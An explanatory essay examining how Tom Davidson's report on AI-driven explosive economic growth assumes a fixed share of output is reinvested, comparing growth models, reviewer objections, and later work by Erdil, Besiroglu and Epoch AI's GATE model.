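# How Tom Davidson's explosive-growth report assumes AI output is reinvested in capital

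## What the report claims and how it turns output into AI workers

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) is Tom Davidson's study of whether artificial intelligence could make the world economy grow about ten times faster than it does now. He wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a philanthropic funder since renamed Coefficient Giving. He uses growth economics, which studies why output rises over time and how fast. His central argument is that if machines can do the work of people, an economy can use part of its output to build more of those machines, then use part of what they produce to build still more. This loop continues only as long as people put some of the output back into machines instead of consuming it all.

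### The question and the odds

Open Philanthropy was weighing risks from advanced AI against its other causes, and wanted to know when such AI might arrive. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Davidson's, had drafted a forecast for "transformative AI", meaning AI that raises growth in gross world product (GWP, the total value of what the world produces in a year) to roughly 20–30% a year. She thought it about 50% likely by 2050 and 80% likely by 2100. Economists in the survey Davidson relied on expected much slower growth, with a mean estimate of 2.1% a year for income per person up to 2100. Davidson asked whether economics gave good grounds for dismissing Cotra's forecast, and concluded that it did not.

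Davidson defines explosive growth as growth of gross world product above 30% a year. His plain-language companion post, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), compares this with the present rate of about 3%. The world economy now doubles every 20 to 30 years, but at 30% it would double every two or three. The post also gives the example of electrification, which took Britain and the United States from 1880 to 1950 and would have taken seven years at ten times the pace. No country has sustained growth much above 10%, but Davidson does not think this rules out faster growth, because growth has risen above its past range before. On the data he uses, the growth rate took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, and then a few hundred to reach 3%.

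In 2021 Davidson put the probability of explosive growth this century at more than 10%. He combined a better than 30% chance that sufficiently capable AI arrives in time with a better than one-in-three chance that explosive growth then follows. His best guess in Appendix G is about 30%, but for a slightly different event, which is more than ten years of growth above 30% in GWP per person, starting before 2100. The estimate in the companion post is about 25%. He held all these figures loosely, and said that on another day he might have given 15% or 60%.

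Davidson derived the 30% from several estimates. He put about 45% on the arrival by 2080 of a "virtual worker", AI that can do any task a top human worker could do remotely. Given such AI, he estimated an 80% chance that it would have a strong tendency to drive explosive growth and a 25% chance that an unforeseen bottleneck would prevent that growth. Multiplying 80% by the 75% chance of no such bottleneck gives 60%, and 45% of 60% is 27%. He added about one percentage point for the chance of explosive growth by some other route, then rounded the total. The calculation has no separate step for whether people would choose to invest the output. In the companion post, Davidson lists a possible preference for slow, sustainable growth among the reasons for doubt, but he doesn't estimate its probability.

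The 2080 date includes time for reinvestment. In the growth models Davidson studied, growth could take a few decades to reach 30% even after machines can replace people, because enough machines have to be built to add much to the human workforce. He suspected the actual delay would be years rather than decades.

### How a growth model works

A growth model is a set of equations for how much an economy produces and how that amount changes. Output (Y) is a country's GDP or GWP, and the economy produces it by combining several inputs. Capital (K) means durable things that help produce output, such as machines, buildings and computers. Labour (L) means human workers, and technology (A) measures how productively the economy uses capital and labour.

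Economists call an input endogenous when the model itself explains how it changes, and exogenous when its future values come from outside. Labour is often exogenous: forecasters simply take it from the United Nations' population projections. Most of the forecasts to 2100 that Davidson examined treat technology in the same way and let it grow at a steady rate. Capital is typically endogenous, and follows what he calls the standard reinvestment equation:

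dK/dt = sY − δK

The left-hand side is how fast capital changes. On the right, s is the savings rate, the share of output that goes into new capital, and δ is depreciation, the fraction of existing capital that wears out or becomes obsolete each year.

In an invented example, an economy has capital worth 300 and produces 100 in a year. It invests a fifth of its output, which adds 20 to its capital, and loses 5% of its existing capital, which removes 15. It therefore starts the next year with 305 and can produce slightly more. Investing only 15 would have kept its capital at 300, and investing less would have shrunk it.

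With a fixed workforce, this process gradually stops. In Davidson's example, the first billion laptops go to the workers who gain most from them, but after ten billion hardly anyone is left to use another. Suppose capital in the invented economy doubles to 600, but output rises only to 125 because the same people have to run twice as many machines. At the same savings rate, the economy invests 25 and loses 30, so it cannot maintain that much capital. In models of this kind, accumulating capital alone cannot sustain growth, so long-run growth has to come from labour and technology, whose paths the forecaster assumes.

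### Robots as capital and as workers

Davidson's way out is a thought experiment. Google announces tomorrow that it has robots that can do any task a human labourer can do, for less money. He calls the scenario extreme, and uses it because it is easy to put into a model. (His own view is that something weaker than a perfect substitute for people would probably be enough, if explosive growth is possible at all.)

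Robots are machines, so Davidson treats them as a form of capital and gives their stock, R, the same rule as any other capital:

dR/dt = sY − δR

They also do the work of people, so total labour is now human labour plus AI labour, and an economy that is short of workers can build more. In the invented economy with capital of 600, suppose robots have also doubled the workforce. Output then rises from 125 to 200. The economy invests 40 of this, of which 30 replaces ordinary capital that wears out and 10 is left to maintain its robots and build more. Whether 10 is enough depends on what a robot costs.

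In Davidson's terms, labour has become accumulable. An input is accumulable if its stock grows faster when output is higher; formally, for an input X, dX/dt must increase with output Y. Capital is accumulable in every growth model. Labour used to be accumulable too, because when food was scarce, more output fed more people, who produced more output and had more ideas. This changed in the richer countries around 1880, when families began having fewer children even as incomes rose, a shift known as the demographic transition. Since then, extra output has made people richer and better educated but not more numerous.

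Davidson uses this break to explain two patterns that are otherwise hard to reconcile. World growth sped up over much of the past 10,000 years, yet income per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady 2% or so a year since about 1900. He concedes that the older data are weak and that growth may have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE until about 1500 or 1600. If his account is right, AI robots would undo the effect of the demographic transition, so that more output could again lead to more labour. Artificial wombs, genetic engineering or emulations of human brains on computers might do the same. He concentrates on AI because he thinks it is more likely to arrive this century.

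The two loops use output differently. Before 1880, output became labour largely through consumption, as people ate the extra food and the population grew. Nobody had to decide to save for the new workers. Robots can be built only from output that nobody consumes, so the new loop requires saving. However, it escapes a limit on the old loop. In a 2001 model by the economist Charles Jones, which Davidson discusses at length, raising a child takes a fixed amount of a parent's time, and this caps how fast the population can grow. Davidson sees no reason for such a cap to apply to robots.

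### Why growth could speed up

If labour and capital can both expand with output, a shortage of workers no longer slows growth. In Davidson's argument, technology must also improve for growth to keep accelerating.

If every factory in the world were copied, along with its workers and machines, output would double. Nobody would have to invent anything again, because the new factories could use the same designs as the old ones. Davidson takes this point from a 1990 paper by the economist Paul Romer. Ideas are non-rival, meaning that one person's use of an idea leaves just as much of it for everyone else. Any number of factories can use the same solar panel design at once, while a machine or a worker can serve only one. If technology doubled as well, each factory would also be more productive, so output would more than double. Economists call this increasing returns to scale.

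Davidson uses a simplified model to show how increasing returns affect growth. Capital is the only input, with Y = K^α, and there is no depreciation, so dK/dt = sY. The growth rate of capital is then sY/K. If α = 1.5, doubling capital multiplies both output and investment by 2^1.5, or about 2.83. Since capital has only doubled, its growth rate is now about 1.41 times what it was, and each doubling takes less time than the one before. With α = 1 the growth rate would stay constant, and with a lower α it would fall.

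Growth whose yearly percentage rate keeps rising in this way is super-exponential. In the real economy, new ideas tend to become harder to find, which works against this acceleration. Whether growth still speeds up depends on the model and its parameters.

### Three meanings of "reinvested"

Throughout, a single variable, s, represents the decision to put output back into production. But "output is reinvested" can mean at least three things, and any one of them can change without the others.

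The most familiar meaning of s is the share of output that people invest. Davidson usually describes s this way, and in places he relies on the fact that a share cannot exceed 1.

A second factor is how much capital each unit of investment buys. If the price of a robot halves, people can buy twice as many without saving more. In a technical appendix, "Endogenous and exogenous growth models", Davidson writes that his savings term covers this as well as the share of output invested. The two uses are hard to reconcile, because the share can't exceed 1, while the number of robots that a unit of output can buy has no such limit.

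He relies heavily on this second meaning when he answers the objection that ideas are getting harder to find. Economists use a parameter, φ, to describe how the existing level of technology affects further progress; the lower φ is, the faster ideas get harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated φ at −2.1 for the United States economy as a whole and 0.8 for a measure of computer hardware. Data from Tamay Besiroglu gave 0.85 for machine-learning software. Hardware and software largely determine how many AI systems a given investment can buy, so Davidson built a toy model around them. In the model, half of the economy's AI systems do research on ordinary technology, and the other half look for more efficient ways to make AI systems. If φ is above zero for the second kind of research, the number of AI systems grows super-exponentially even if s stays the same, whatever φ is for ordinary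 technology. Davidson says this is possible, but that the estimates do not show it to be likely.

Davidson does not specify a separate share of investment for AI in the main text or the appendices. His equation for robots reuses the s from the equation for ordinary capital, with no rule for dividing investment between the two. That division matters because an economy could invest a fifth of its output and put nearly all of that investment into houses and roads.

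Davidson comes close to the question in a few places. David Roodman, another colleague at Open Philanthropy, had built a model of very long-run growth with separate investment shares for capital, labour and technology. Davidson suggests that the model's rule for labour would suit a world in which AI can replace people, if "labour" includes AI systems, but he does not say how large labour's share of investment would be. The question does not arise in his own toy model, because he interprets all the capital in it as AI systems. He also summarises a model by the economist Robin Hanson that separates computers from other capital, but he does not report how investment is divided between them.

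The closest thing to a measurement of how much investment would go to AI workers once they existed is a test by the economist William Nordhaus, one of several he ran on American data to see whether explosive growth was approaching. It tracks information capital as a share of all capital. By Davidson's reading, a naive extrapolation of that trend puts explosive growth more than a hundred years away. The test is only a rough guide because it covers computing equipment in general and measures the stock built up by past investment rather than new investment.

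In Davidson's scenario, investors have a reason to invest in robots, since the robots cost less than the people they replace. He doesn't specify how much money they would invest or how quickly.

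## How each family of models feeds output back into capital

Appendix C of Davidson's report lists the growth models behind his argument and the condition under which growth accelerates in each. The models differ mainly in what output can be invested in. In some, it can be invested in machines, people and better technology. In others, it can be invested only in machines, and technology either comes from research that the machines help with or improves at a rate the modeller chooses.

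Most of these models raise each input to a power, called its exponent, and multiply the results together. If capital has an exponent of 0.4, increasing capital alone by 1% raises output by about 0.4%. A model has increasing returns when the exponents of the inputs that grow with output add up to more than 1.

### Output that buys machines, people and technology

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, modelled the very long run of economic history, in which every input except natural resources depends on output. Davidson's simplified version has four equations:

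Y = A K^α L^β W^(1−α−β)

dK/dt = s_K Y − δ_K K

dL/dt = s_L Y − δ_L L

dA/dt = s_A A^(φ_A) Y − δ_A A

W is land, which never changes. Capital, labour and technology each receive a fixed share of output and lose a fixed fraction each year, so labour and technology follow the same reinvestment equation as capital, except that the equation for technology also includes the factor A^(φ_A). This factor makes the return on research spending depend on how advanced technology already is. If φ_A is negative, a given amount of research spending produces a smaller improvement as technology advances.

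In his own, slightly larger model, Roodman uses illustrative investment rates of 0.25 for capital, 0.2 for population, 0.04 for education and skills, and 0.025 for technology. Each rate reflects both the share of output invested and the conversion of that output into units of the input. Roodman follows the standard Solow–Swan growth model in fixing these rates in advance instead of deriving them from what people would choose.

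Growth accelerates in Davidson's version if

α + β > −φ_A / (1 − φ_A)

To see where this comes from, suppose that land has an exponent of 0.1, so that α + β = 0.9, and that capital and labour are both growing by 1% a year. Output also has to grow by 1%, or investment will fall behind the stocks it expands. Capital and labour contribute 0.9 points of that growth, so technology has to contribute 0.1. The research budget is a fixed share of output, so it also grows by 1%. But research gets harder as technology improves, and the budget needed for each further percentage gain rises by (1 − φ_A) times 0.1%. If φ_A is −3, that is 0.4%, so the budget grows faster than the difficulty and technology speeds up. The two grow at the same rate only when φ_A is −9, so the condition holds for any value above that.

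Roodman estimated the value of −3 by reworking the study by Bloom and colleagues that found −2.1 for the United States, but the two numbers measure different things. Bloom and colleagues treat researchers as the input to research, so they divide research spending by the wages of skilled workers to measure research effort. In Roodman's model the input is output itself, so he divides the same spending by consumer prices. His φ_A also leaves out the effect of better technology on output, and therefore on the research budget. Including this effect raises the exponent on technology by 1, from −3 to −2, close to the figure from Bloom and colleagues. Roodman's estimate is therefore no more pessimistic about research than theirs, even though −3 is the lower number.

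Even −3 is far above −9, so in this model growth would still accelerate if research became harder much faster than it has. The result depends much more on the assumption that output buys labour. If labour instead grows independently of output, the condition becomes α > −φ_A / (1 − φ_A). With a capital exponent of 0.4, φ_A would then have to be above about −0.67, so −3 would not meet the condition.

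Davidson uses this comparison to argue that the demographic transition, rather than harder research, ended the long acceleration in world growth. One estimate counts against this argument. Roodman's method, applied to data from 10,000 BCE onwards, gives a φ_A of 0.2, which is high enough for growth to accelerate without reinvesting output in labour. Davidson doubts that this value describes the modern economy, because growth in the leading countries has not accelerated for about 120 years. He suspects that it also reflects one-off improvements, such as better research institutions. Data from 1000 CE onwards give −1.3, a value at which growth again accelerates only if output is reinvested in labour.

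Davidson also includes the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 model of the older loop, in which extra output led to a larger population. The model has no capital or savings rate, and income per person stays fixed near subsistence. With φ at −2.1, growth accelerates if land's exponent is below about a third. Kremer used a third as a high-end estimate of land's share of output, so this case has much less room for error than Roodman's.

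An economy that meets the condition either accelerates or decays, so growth is not guaranteed. Roodman shows this with two simulations that start with the same population and almost the same amounts of everything else, 0.03107 in one and 0.03117 in the other. The economy with the lower start sinks into a poverty trap because depreciation dominates, while the other stagnates for a long time and then explodes. Davidson's condition assumes that growth is already positive.

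### Reinvestment inside a fitted constant

Roodman could not work out from a formula when his multi-input economy would take off. For his forecasts he therefore reduced it to a single variable, gross world product, and added random shocks. Without the shocks, the equation is

dY/dt = sY^(1+B) + δY

In this model, output feeds directly into more output. The exponent B controls acceleration, and growth speeds up if B is above zero. δ, a small negative number, represents depreciation. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a plain-language account of the work, describes the underlying curve as a special case of standard growth models with fixed reinvestment rates.

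Like Davidson's savings term, the s in this equation covers both the share of output invested and what that investment achieved. Roodman estimated s and B from the historical record. On his preferred data, s is about 0.00015 and B is 0.55. With output in billions of dollars, world product in 2019 was 73,600, so the equation gives a growth rate of 0.00015 × 73,600^0.55, or about 7%. Each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.55, or 1.46.

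Such a small s could mean that people living near subsistence invested little in knowledge, or that their investment achieved little, as Roodman suggests about a similar value from a longer data series. The equation cannot separate these explanations, so it offers no evidence on how much of their output people would invest in AI.

Davidson reports that Roodman's model, as fitted in 2020, gives a median date of 2043 for the first year of growth above 30%, with an 80% range of 2034 to 2065. Roodman's headline date, 2047, is when output becomes infinite in the model, which he does not take literally.

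There are good reasons to discount the 2043 date. Roodman's model gives a median growth rate of 7.1% for 2020, more than twice the recent pace. Davidson built a variant that starts from the actual growth rate, and its median date is 2082. He also notes that the leading economies have devoted a rising share of output to research while their growth has stayed constant. Roodman's model predicts accelerating growth even when that share is fixed, so constant growth with a rising share is a bigger problem for the model than constant growth alone would be.

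### Output that buys machines, which also do research

The next family descends from semi-endogenous growth models, in which technology comes from research and each percentage gain takes more effort than the last. Davidson starts from a 2017 model by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, and adds a fixed factor, W, to make acceleration harder:

Y = A^η K^α L_Y^γ W^(1−α−γ)

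dA/dt = A^φ K^β L_A^λ W^(1−β−λ)

dK/dt = sY − δK

Here, output is reinvested only in capital, which helps produce both goods, with exponent α, and ideas, with exponent β. Investment therefore improves technology even though no share of output is set aside for research. The parameter η is the effect of technology on output.

The equations divide workers between making goods, L_Y, and doing research, L_A, but the whole capital stock K appears in both equations, as if every machine could work in a factory and a laboratory at the same time. Dividing capital in constant proportions would change only the speed of the process. In practice, however, investors would have to decide how many AI systems to use for research, and the model omits that decision.

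Growth accelerates if

ηβ / (1 − α) > 1 − φ

This can be read as a test of whether the loop from capital to technology and back amplifies growth. Suppose capital grows by 1% a year and the number of workers is constant. Research then has more capital, and technology ends up growing by β/(1 − φ)% a year. That growth can in turn support capital growth η/(1 − α) times as large. If the resulting capital growth exceeds the original 1%, each pass through the loop makes growth faster.

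For the present economy, Davidson sets η at 1, rounds the estimate from Bloom and colleagues to φ = −2, and gives capital an exponent of 0.4 in both goods and research. The left side of the condition is then 0.4/0.6, or 0.67, and the right side is 3. Capital growth of 1% produces 0.22% capital growth after one pass through the loop, so the process fades. Growth would accelerate only if the exponent exceeded 0.75 in both activities. Davidson thinks this is unlikely within a couple of decades on current trends, but possible by the end of the century.

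With full automation, machines also take over labour's part. If the fixed factor keeps an exponent of 0.1, capital's exponent rises to 0.9 in both goods and research. The left side is now 0.9/0.1, or 9, while the right side is still 3, and capital growth of 1% comes back as 3%. Research is just as difficult as before, but output can now buy nearly everything that production and research require.

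It matters that machines replace people in both activities. Davidson examines this using the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can stand in for another. A fixed number of workers limits what any quantity of machines can achieve if the elasticity is below 1, but adding machines is enough to keep production rising if it is above 1. The table applies his conditions to the same values, with η = 1, φ = −2 and α = β = 0.9.

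| Where machines can readily replace people | Condition for accelerating growth | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neither goods nor research | φ > 1 | Fails |
| Goods only | φ > 1 or α ≥ 1 | Fails |
| Research only | ηβ > 1 − φ | Fails: 0.9 against 3 |
| Both goods and research | ηβ/(1 − α) > 1 − φ | Holds: 9 against 3 |

The "goods only" result depends on the fixed factor. Economists commonly assume that doubling both capital and labour doubles output, which makes α equal to 1. Under that assumption, automating goods production alone would be enough for explosive growth. It is not enough in Davidson's model, which includes land and natural resources as a fixed factor. Automating research alone would not be enough even without the fixed factor, unless φ were above zero.

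The value of φ is also uncertain, because Bloom and colleagues estimated it with a model in which people are the only input to research, while Davidson uses it in one where capital is also an input. He acknowledges that including capital might change the estimate somewhat. The margin between 9 and 3 leaves room for error, since with α and β at 0.9, φ could fall almost to −8 before the condition failed.

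The economist Philip Trammell noticed an error in the original proof of this condition. Davidson's page now links to Trammell's corrected proof, and the condition is unchanged.

Technology can also improve as a by-product of investment in capital, without separate research, so there is again only one investment decision. In a 1962 model by the economist Kenneth Arrow, firms learn by doing, so workers become more productive as the economy accumulates capital. Ordinarily, this learning is too weak for capital alone to sustain growth. But if robots can do the work of people, Davidson shows that output depends on capital raised to the power 1 + γ(1 − α), where γ is the strength of the learning effect. Any learning makes this power greater than 1, so growth accelerates.

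### Technology that improves from outside

Davidson also considers models that leave research out. One, from Nordhaus, has technology improving at a constant rate g_A and making capital more productive:

Y = F(AK, L)

F is a function that combines machines and people with a chosen elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is below 1, the fixed workforce eventually limits production and output stagnates, however much the economy invests. If it is above 1, capital comes to do nearly all the work, and the equation approaches Y = AK. Capital then grows at the rate sA − δ, and output grows at

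sA − δ + g_A

The growth rate keeps rising because A does. Suppose robots now do all the work in the invented economy, which invests a fifth of its output and loses 5% of its capital each year. If a year's output is a third of the capital stock, capital grows by 1.7% a year. Once technology has doubled, capital grows by 8.3% a year, and after another doubling, by 21.7%. The growth rate rises without limit, but not necessarily quickly. If technology improves by 2% a year, each doubling takes 35 years.

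Output stays finite at every date in this model, unlike in Roodman's, where it becomes infinite at a particular date. If technology stopped improving, A would stay at the level it had reached and growth would stay at sA − δ, which could still be very fast. Growth accelerates only if technology makes machines more productive. If technology improved only human labour, A would not rise in the AK equation and growth would settle at a constant rate.

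Adding a fixed factor removes the acceleration. Davidson bases this version on a 2001 model by Hanson:

Y = (AK)^α L^β W^(1−α−β)

With a constant workforce, output and capital eventually grow at the same rate, g. Output growth is then α(g_A + g), because both technology and capital enter with exponent α. Setting this equal to g gives

g = αg_A / (1 − α)

Output grows at a constant multiple of technology's growth rate. Automation raises this multiple by transferring some of labour's exponent to capital, but the increase happens once, so growth does not keep accelerating. With α = 0.4 and β = 0.5, the multiple is 0.67. It rises to 1.9 if machines take over half of labour's exponent, and to 9 if they take over all of it. Most of the gain therefore comes from the last part of automation, when few tasks still depend on a fixed number of people.

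Whether this amounts to explosive growth depends on how fast technology improves. At a multiple of 9, technology must improve by 3.3% a year for growth to reach 30%. In Hanson's fuller model, full automation raises growth from 4.3% a year to 45%, because the model assumes that computers double in productivity every two years. Davidson accepts that growth may not reach 30% in the simpler version.

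The growth rate in the Nordhaus model includes the savings rate, s, and a larger s means faster growth. The acceleration conditions for Roodman's model and the semi-endogenous model contain only exponents and a measure of how quickly research gets harder, so they are the same whether an economy invests 5% of its output or 50%. Guilhermo Costa's mathematical derivations for the report still depend on investment, because he assumes "sufficient saving" throughout, though he gives no figure for how much is sufficient. In the model with variable substitution, he also assumes that investment at least covers depreciation.

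## What reviewers and later economists said about the assumption

Davidson had experts review the report and published the comments of the eight who agreed. These reviewers include the economists Ben Jones, Dietrich Vollrath and Paul Gaggl, who read the final version, and Anton Korinek. None of these four disputes the fixed savings rate directly, though Vollrath comes close.

### How many robots people would want

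Vollrath's main objection was that fast growth in productivity need not mean fast growth in output. If productivity rises by 30% a year and only a third of the gain reaches wages, real pay doubles every seven years, and someone who starts work at 21 can retire by 35. If people cut the labour and capital they supply about as fast as productivity rises, output doesn't grow.

Davidson replied that shorter working hours would matter less once machines did the work, because output would then depend only on capital and technology, as in Y = AK. Vollrath thought this equation would probably hold eventually, but said that people might respond to higher productivity by holding less capital, since one family can use only so many robot servants. Davidson asked whether people might then prefer less capital and slower growth even if they could have 30% growth without working, and Vollrath said yes. That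 preference would mean a lower s in the reinvestment equation, although neither of them put it that way or suggested a number.

Vollrath also argued that spending shifts towards products with slower productivity growth. When refrigerators get cheaper, people spend the extra money on holidays or surgery rather than on more refrigerators. If productivity grows by 50% a year in one product and 10% in another, spending moves to the second and overall growth falls towards 10%. This would slow growth at any savings rate, so the objection is separate from the one about robot servants.

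Davidson answered that average world income is about a sixth of the American average, and that some people already consume 10 to 1,000 times as much as the average American. Output could therefore grow 60- to 6,000-fold before everyone lived as those people do. Vollrath accepted that poorer countries leave a lot of room for growth. He was less persuaded by the example of the rich, because he thought they buy things like hand-spun suits, which appeal partly because they take so much labour to make. He agreed that people may always want better health, so demand for robots that do medical research might have no natural limit. Even so, he put the probability of explosive growth in output at about zero, and in productivity at perhaps 20%.

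Gaggl was more sympathetic, and asked how long such growth could last. He took $4 billion, about what Bill Gates's fortune had grown by in a year, as a rough upper limit on what one person can consume in a year. Starting from an average income of about $23,000, growth of 30% a year would bring everyone to that limit in about 46 years. Gaggl wondered what further AI-driven research would be for after that. He called the end point "Golden Rule consumption". In the theory of saving, this term means the highest consumption that an economy can sustain by choosing its savings rate, but Gaggl used it to mean a limit on what people can enjoy and did not discuss the savings rate.

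Davidson replied that research could still improve consumption without using more resources, and Gaggl agreed that growth might continue for many reasons. Gaggl's limit is also more than 170,000 times average income, so it would hardly prevent explosive growth from starting. People might lose interest in saving long before they reached it, but his calculation doesn't address that.

### What the investment would buy

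Jones, a co-author of the 2017 model that Davidson adapted for automated research, thought 30% growth very unlikely. He questions what investment could achieve and does not mention the savings rate. Doubling productivity every two and a half years would probably require a huge amount of new equipment, and the owners of existing equipment would try to block it. More machines might also produce little. For example, if AI drives every car, adding cars may cause traffic jams and will not get anyone across town faster, because that requires inventing a faster vehicle.

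Davidson thought much of the growth would need little new infrastructure. He said AI systems could give expert medical, legal or business advice and might spread the living standards of today's rich to everyone else. Jones answered that countries are often poor because of bad governance, which AI does not obviously fix, and that abundant AI services would become so cheap that they hardly counted in GDP. He found a decade or so of 30% growth more plausible than longer sustained growth at that rate.

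In the models' terms, Jones's argument is about how much output each unit of capital produces. If additional machines produce little, growth is slow even when people save a lot. People would also have less reason to save, because their savings would earn less.

In *Comments on GWP Growth*, Korinek asked what would be growing. GDP counts what people consume and what they invest in capital goods, so it includes a new server farm. But most of what an AI system uses up, such as energy and maintenance, counts as an intermediate good and does not add to human GDP. He imagined two islands that trade with each other. AI systems on one almost double their output every year, while human GDP on the other rises modestly because AI services are a small part of what people buy and energy keeps getting more expensive. Korinek considered an AI take-off with a relatively stagnant human economy a central scenario.

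Davidson drew a similar distinction in his exchange with Jones, where he suggested that growth of 30% a year could last longer if output included what AI systems and robots consume. If an AI economy could grow by reinvesting its own output, how much human households save might matter little to its growth. But gross world product, the measure Davidson set out to forecast, would leave out much of that growth.

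Davidson spelled out the reinvestment assumption in his questions to Korinek, where he called labour endogenous if, roughly, a constant proportion of output goes into increasing the labour supply. Korinek did not comment on the constant proportion. He answered that the condition for accelerating growth should concern increasing returns to all the inputs that can accumulate, not labour in particular. Davidson adopted this wording, which made his argument more general but left the savings rate fixed.

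### How much people would choose to save

A fixed savings rate is a simplification, because people choose how much to save and their choice depends on what saving earns. Economists often model this choice with the Ramsey–Cass–Koopmans framework, in which a household plans its consumption over time to get the most value from it. The result is a rule for how fast consumption grows:

growth of consumption = (r − ρ) / θ

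Here r is the return on capital after depreciation, and ρ is impatience, the rate at which the household discounts the future. θ measures how fast extra consumption loses value. Doubling consumption halves the value of one more unit if θ is 1, cuts it to a quarter if θ is 2, and cuts it to an eighth if θ is 3.

The rule comes from a household's choice between consuming this year and consuming next year. If it gives up one unit of consumption today, it can have 1 + r units next year. The more it postpones, the richer it will be next year and the less it will value the extra units. It stops postponing more when doing so would no longer make it better off. With a return of 5%, impatience of 2% and θ at 2, consumption grows by 1.5% a year, close to recent growth in rich countries.

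If AI has made labour a form of capital, output is Y = AK. With A at 0.7 and depreciation (δ) at 5%, a unit of capital produces 0.7 units of output a year and loses 0.05, so the return is 65%. Subtracting 2% for impatience leaves 63%, and under the rule, dividing that by θ gives the growth rate of consumption, g. Capital has to grow at the same rate, so sA − δ = g, and the savings rate s is (g + δ)/A.

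| θ | Yearly growth | Savings rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | about 97% |
| 2 | 31.5% | about 52% |
| 3 | 21% | about 37% |

If the same economy invested only 20% of its output, it would grow by 9% a year. Growth is faster in all three cases when people choose how much to invest, because a 65% return is a strong reason to save. But growth passes Davidson's 30% threshold only if θ is 2.1 or less, and when θ is 2, people have to invest about half of their output.

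Better technology would relax this condition. With θ at 3, consumption growth reaches 30% once A rises to 0.97, which takes about 16 years if technology improves by 2% a year. In the formula, the savings rate approaches 1/θ as A becomes very large, so people with a θ of 3 would still invest about a third of output, enough for growth to keep rising with A.

This assumes that θ stays constant as people get richer. If Vollrath is right that people eventually run out of uses for more capital, θ should rise with income. If θ were 10, the economy in the example would save 16% of its output and grow by about 6% a year.

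A household that expects to be many times richer in ten years has a reason to spend more now, which would leave less output for building the first robots. A high return on investment gives the household a reason to save instead, but it may not get that return until the robots exist.

One evaluator, Benzell, noticed the same gap in the research that Davidson drew on. Benzell reviewed *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, the published version of the 2017 model that Jones co-wrote, for The Unjournal. According to The Unjournal's summary, Benzell praised the work but thought its treatment of endogenous saving rates could be stronger.

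### The savings rate needed for digital workers

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023, revised 2024), Erdil and Besiroglu kept the savings rate fixed but calculated how high it would have to be for explosive growth. Both worked at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Their paper is not fully independent of Davidson's report, because Open Philanthropy supported their work and Davidson commented on it.

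Their model has two stocks, workers L and ordinary capital K, and output depends on both:

Y = A L^α K^(1−α)

dL/dt = sfY/c − δ_L L

dK/dt = s(1 − f)Y − δ_K K

L includes people and AI systems, and c is the cost of building an AI system that does the work of one person. The model adds f, the share of investment that goes to AI, which Davidson had left unspecified. Technology does not improve in this model, so growth comes only from adding workers and capital.

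With α at 0.7 and depreciation small enough to ignore, Erdil and Besiroglu found that steady growth exceeds 30% a year if

c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

The exponent arises because growth is proportional to s and inversely proportional to c^0.7. If an AI worker costs twice as much, people have to save about 1.6 times as much to keep the same growth rate.

They based c on an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. At the hardware prices they used, that much computing costs about $15,000 per worker, and the condition then requires a savings rate of about 20%. They compared this with historical rates in Western countries and noted that Japan, China and Singapore have saved much more. If capital and AI systems lose 30% of their value each year, the economy has to add 60% to its stocks to grow by 30%, so the required rate doubles to 40%. They noted that East Asian countries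 have reached this level too.

The 20% savings rate depends heavily on the cost of an AI worker. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledged that explosive growth looks unlikely at current prices if the brain performs 10^16 operations a second, a higher-end estimate. In their formula, each AI worker would then cost $150,000, and people would have to invest all of their output. The $15,000 cost per worker also doesn't include a body. They put a typical industrial robot at around $100,000, and adding one to every worker would raise the required savings rate to about 83%. However, many jobs need no robot, and robots may get cheaper as factories make more of them. The price of computing was also halving about every two and a half years. If the total cost per worker fell to a tenth of $15,000, a savings rate of 4% would be enough.

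They did not predict how much people would save. AI might raise saving by making investment more productive and by concentrating wealth among people who save a lot. It might lower saving if people who expected to be rich later spent more now.

They also examined the delay between investing and having the new capital. When they replaced current investment with a weighted average of past investment, growth fell only slightly. Delays would prevent explosive growth only if investment adjusted much more slowly than the economy grew. China has sustained growth of about 10% a year and briefly reached 15%, so in their view explosive growth only requires doubling a known rate, with AI helping to build the capital. They judged it unlikely that a shortage of land, energy or capital would block explosive growth. China's growth is weaker evidence than it sounds, because China could copy equipment and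 methods that already existed elsewhere.

### Investment as a choice in GATE

*GATE* (2025), a larger model from Epoch AI, replaces the fixed savings rate with an imaginary planner who decides how much the world consumes and invests. The planner seeks the highest present value of consumption for a representative household and divides investment among computing equipment, research on AI hardware and software, and ordinary capital. More computing power lets AI take over more tasks, which raises output and makes further investment in AI more affordable and more worthwhile.

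*GATE* includes adjustment costs, which make it expensive for the planner to expand computing equipment or other capital quickly. Users can also add a fixed factor such as land. The model leaves out technological progress unrelated to AI, so it may understate growth in that respect.

Even with these costs, the default settings produced growth of 23% in 2027. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* calls this "extremely unlikely" to be correct. The figure also startled the hosts of the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. A growth model that lets people choose their savings rate can still forecast rapid growth, because a planner who knows that AI will pay off has a strong incentive to invest heavily in advance.

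Epoch AI built three optional additions to moderate the forecasts, two of them by reducing investment. One accounts for developers investing too little in research because others capture some of its benefits. Another makes investors uncertain about how much work AI will be able to automate, and lets them revise their estimates as they see results. The third makes it harder for displaced workers to move to other tasks. All three are off by default.

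The economist Ben Golub, in a review published by Epoch AI, admired the model but wanted it to say more about how actual investment differs from what a planner would choose. The two would match if markets were complete and research had no side effects on others. Taxes and subsidies make them differ, and Golub thought these could have large effects on when automation happens. In the worked example above, a tax of half the 65% return would reduce growth from 31.5% to about 15% a year when θ is 2.

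Distortions could also raise investment. Golub noted that firms competing for a monopoly may invest more than a planner would, and that AI developers do not bear all the risks they create. He was therefore not convinced that markets spend too little on AI research. He also asked for a better explanation of the adjustment costs and called some of the assumptions about them controversial. These costs limit how fast the planner can expand capital, so the forecasts for particular years depend on them.

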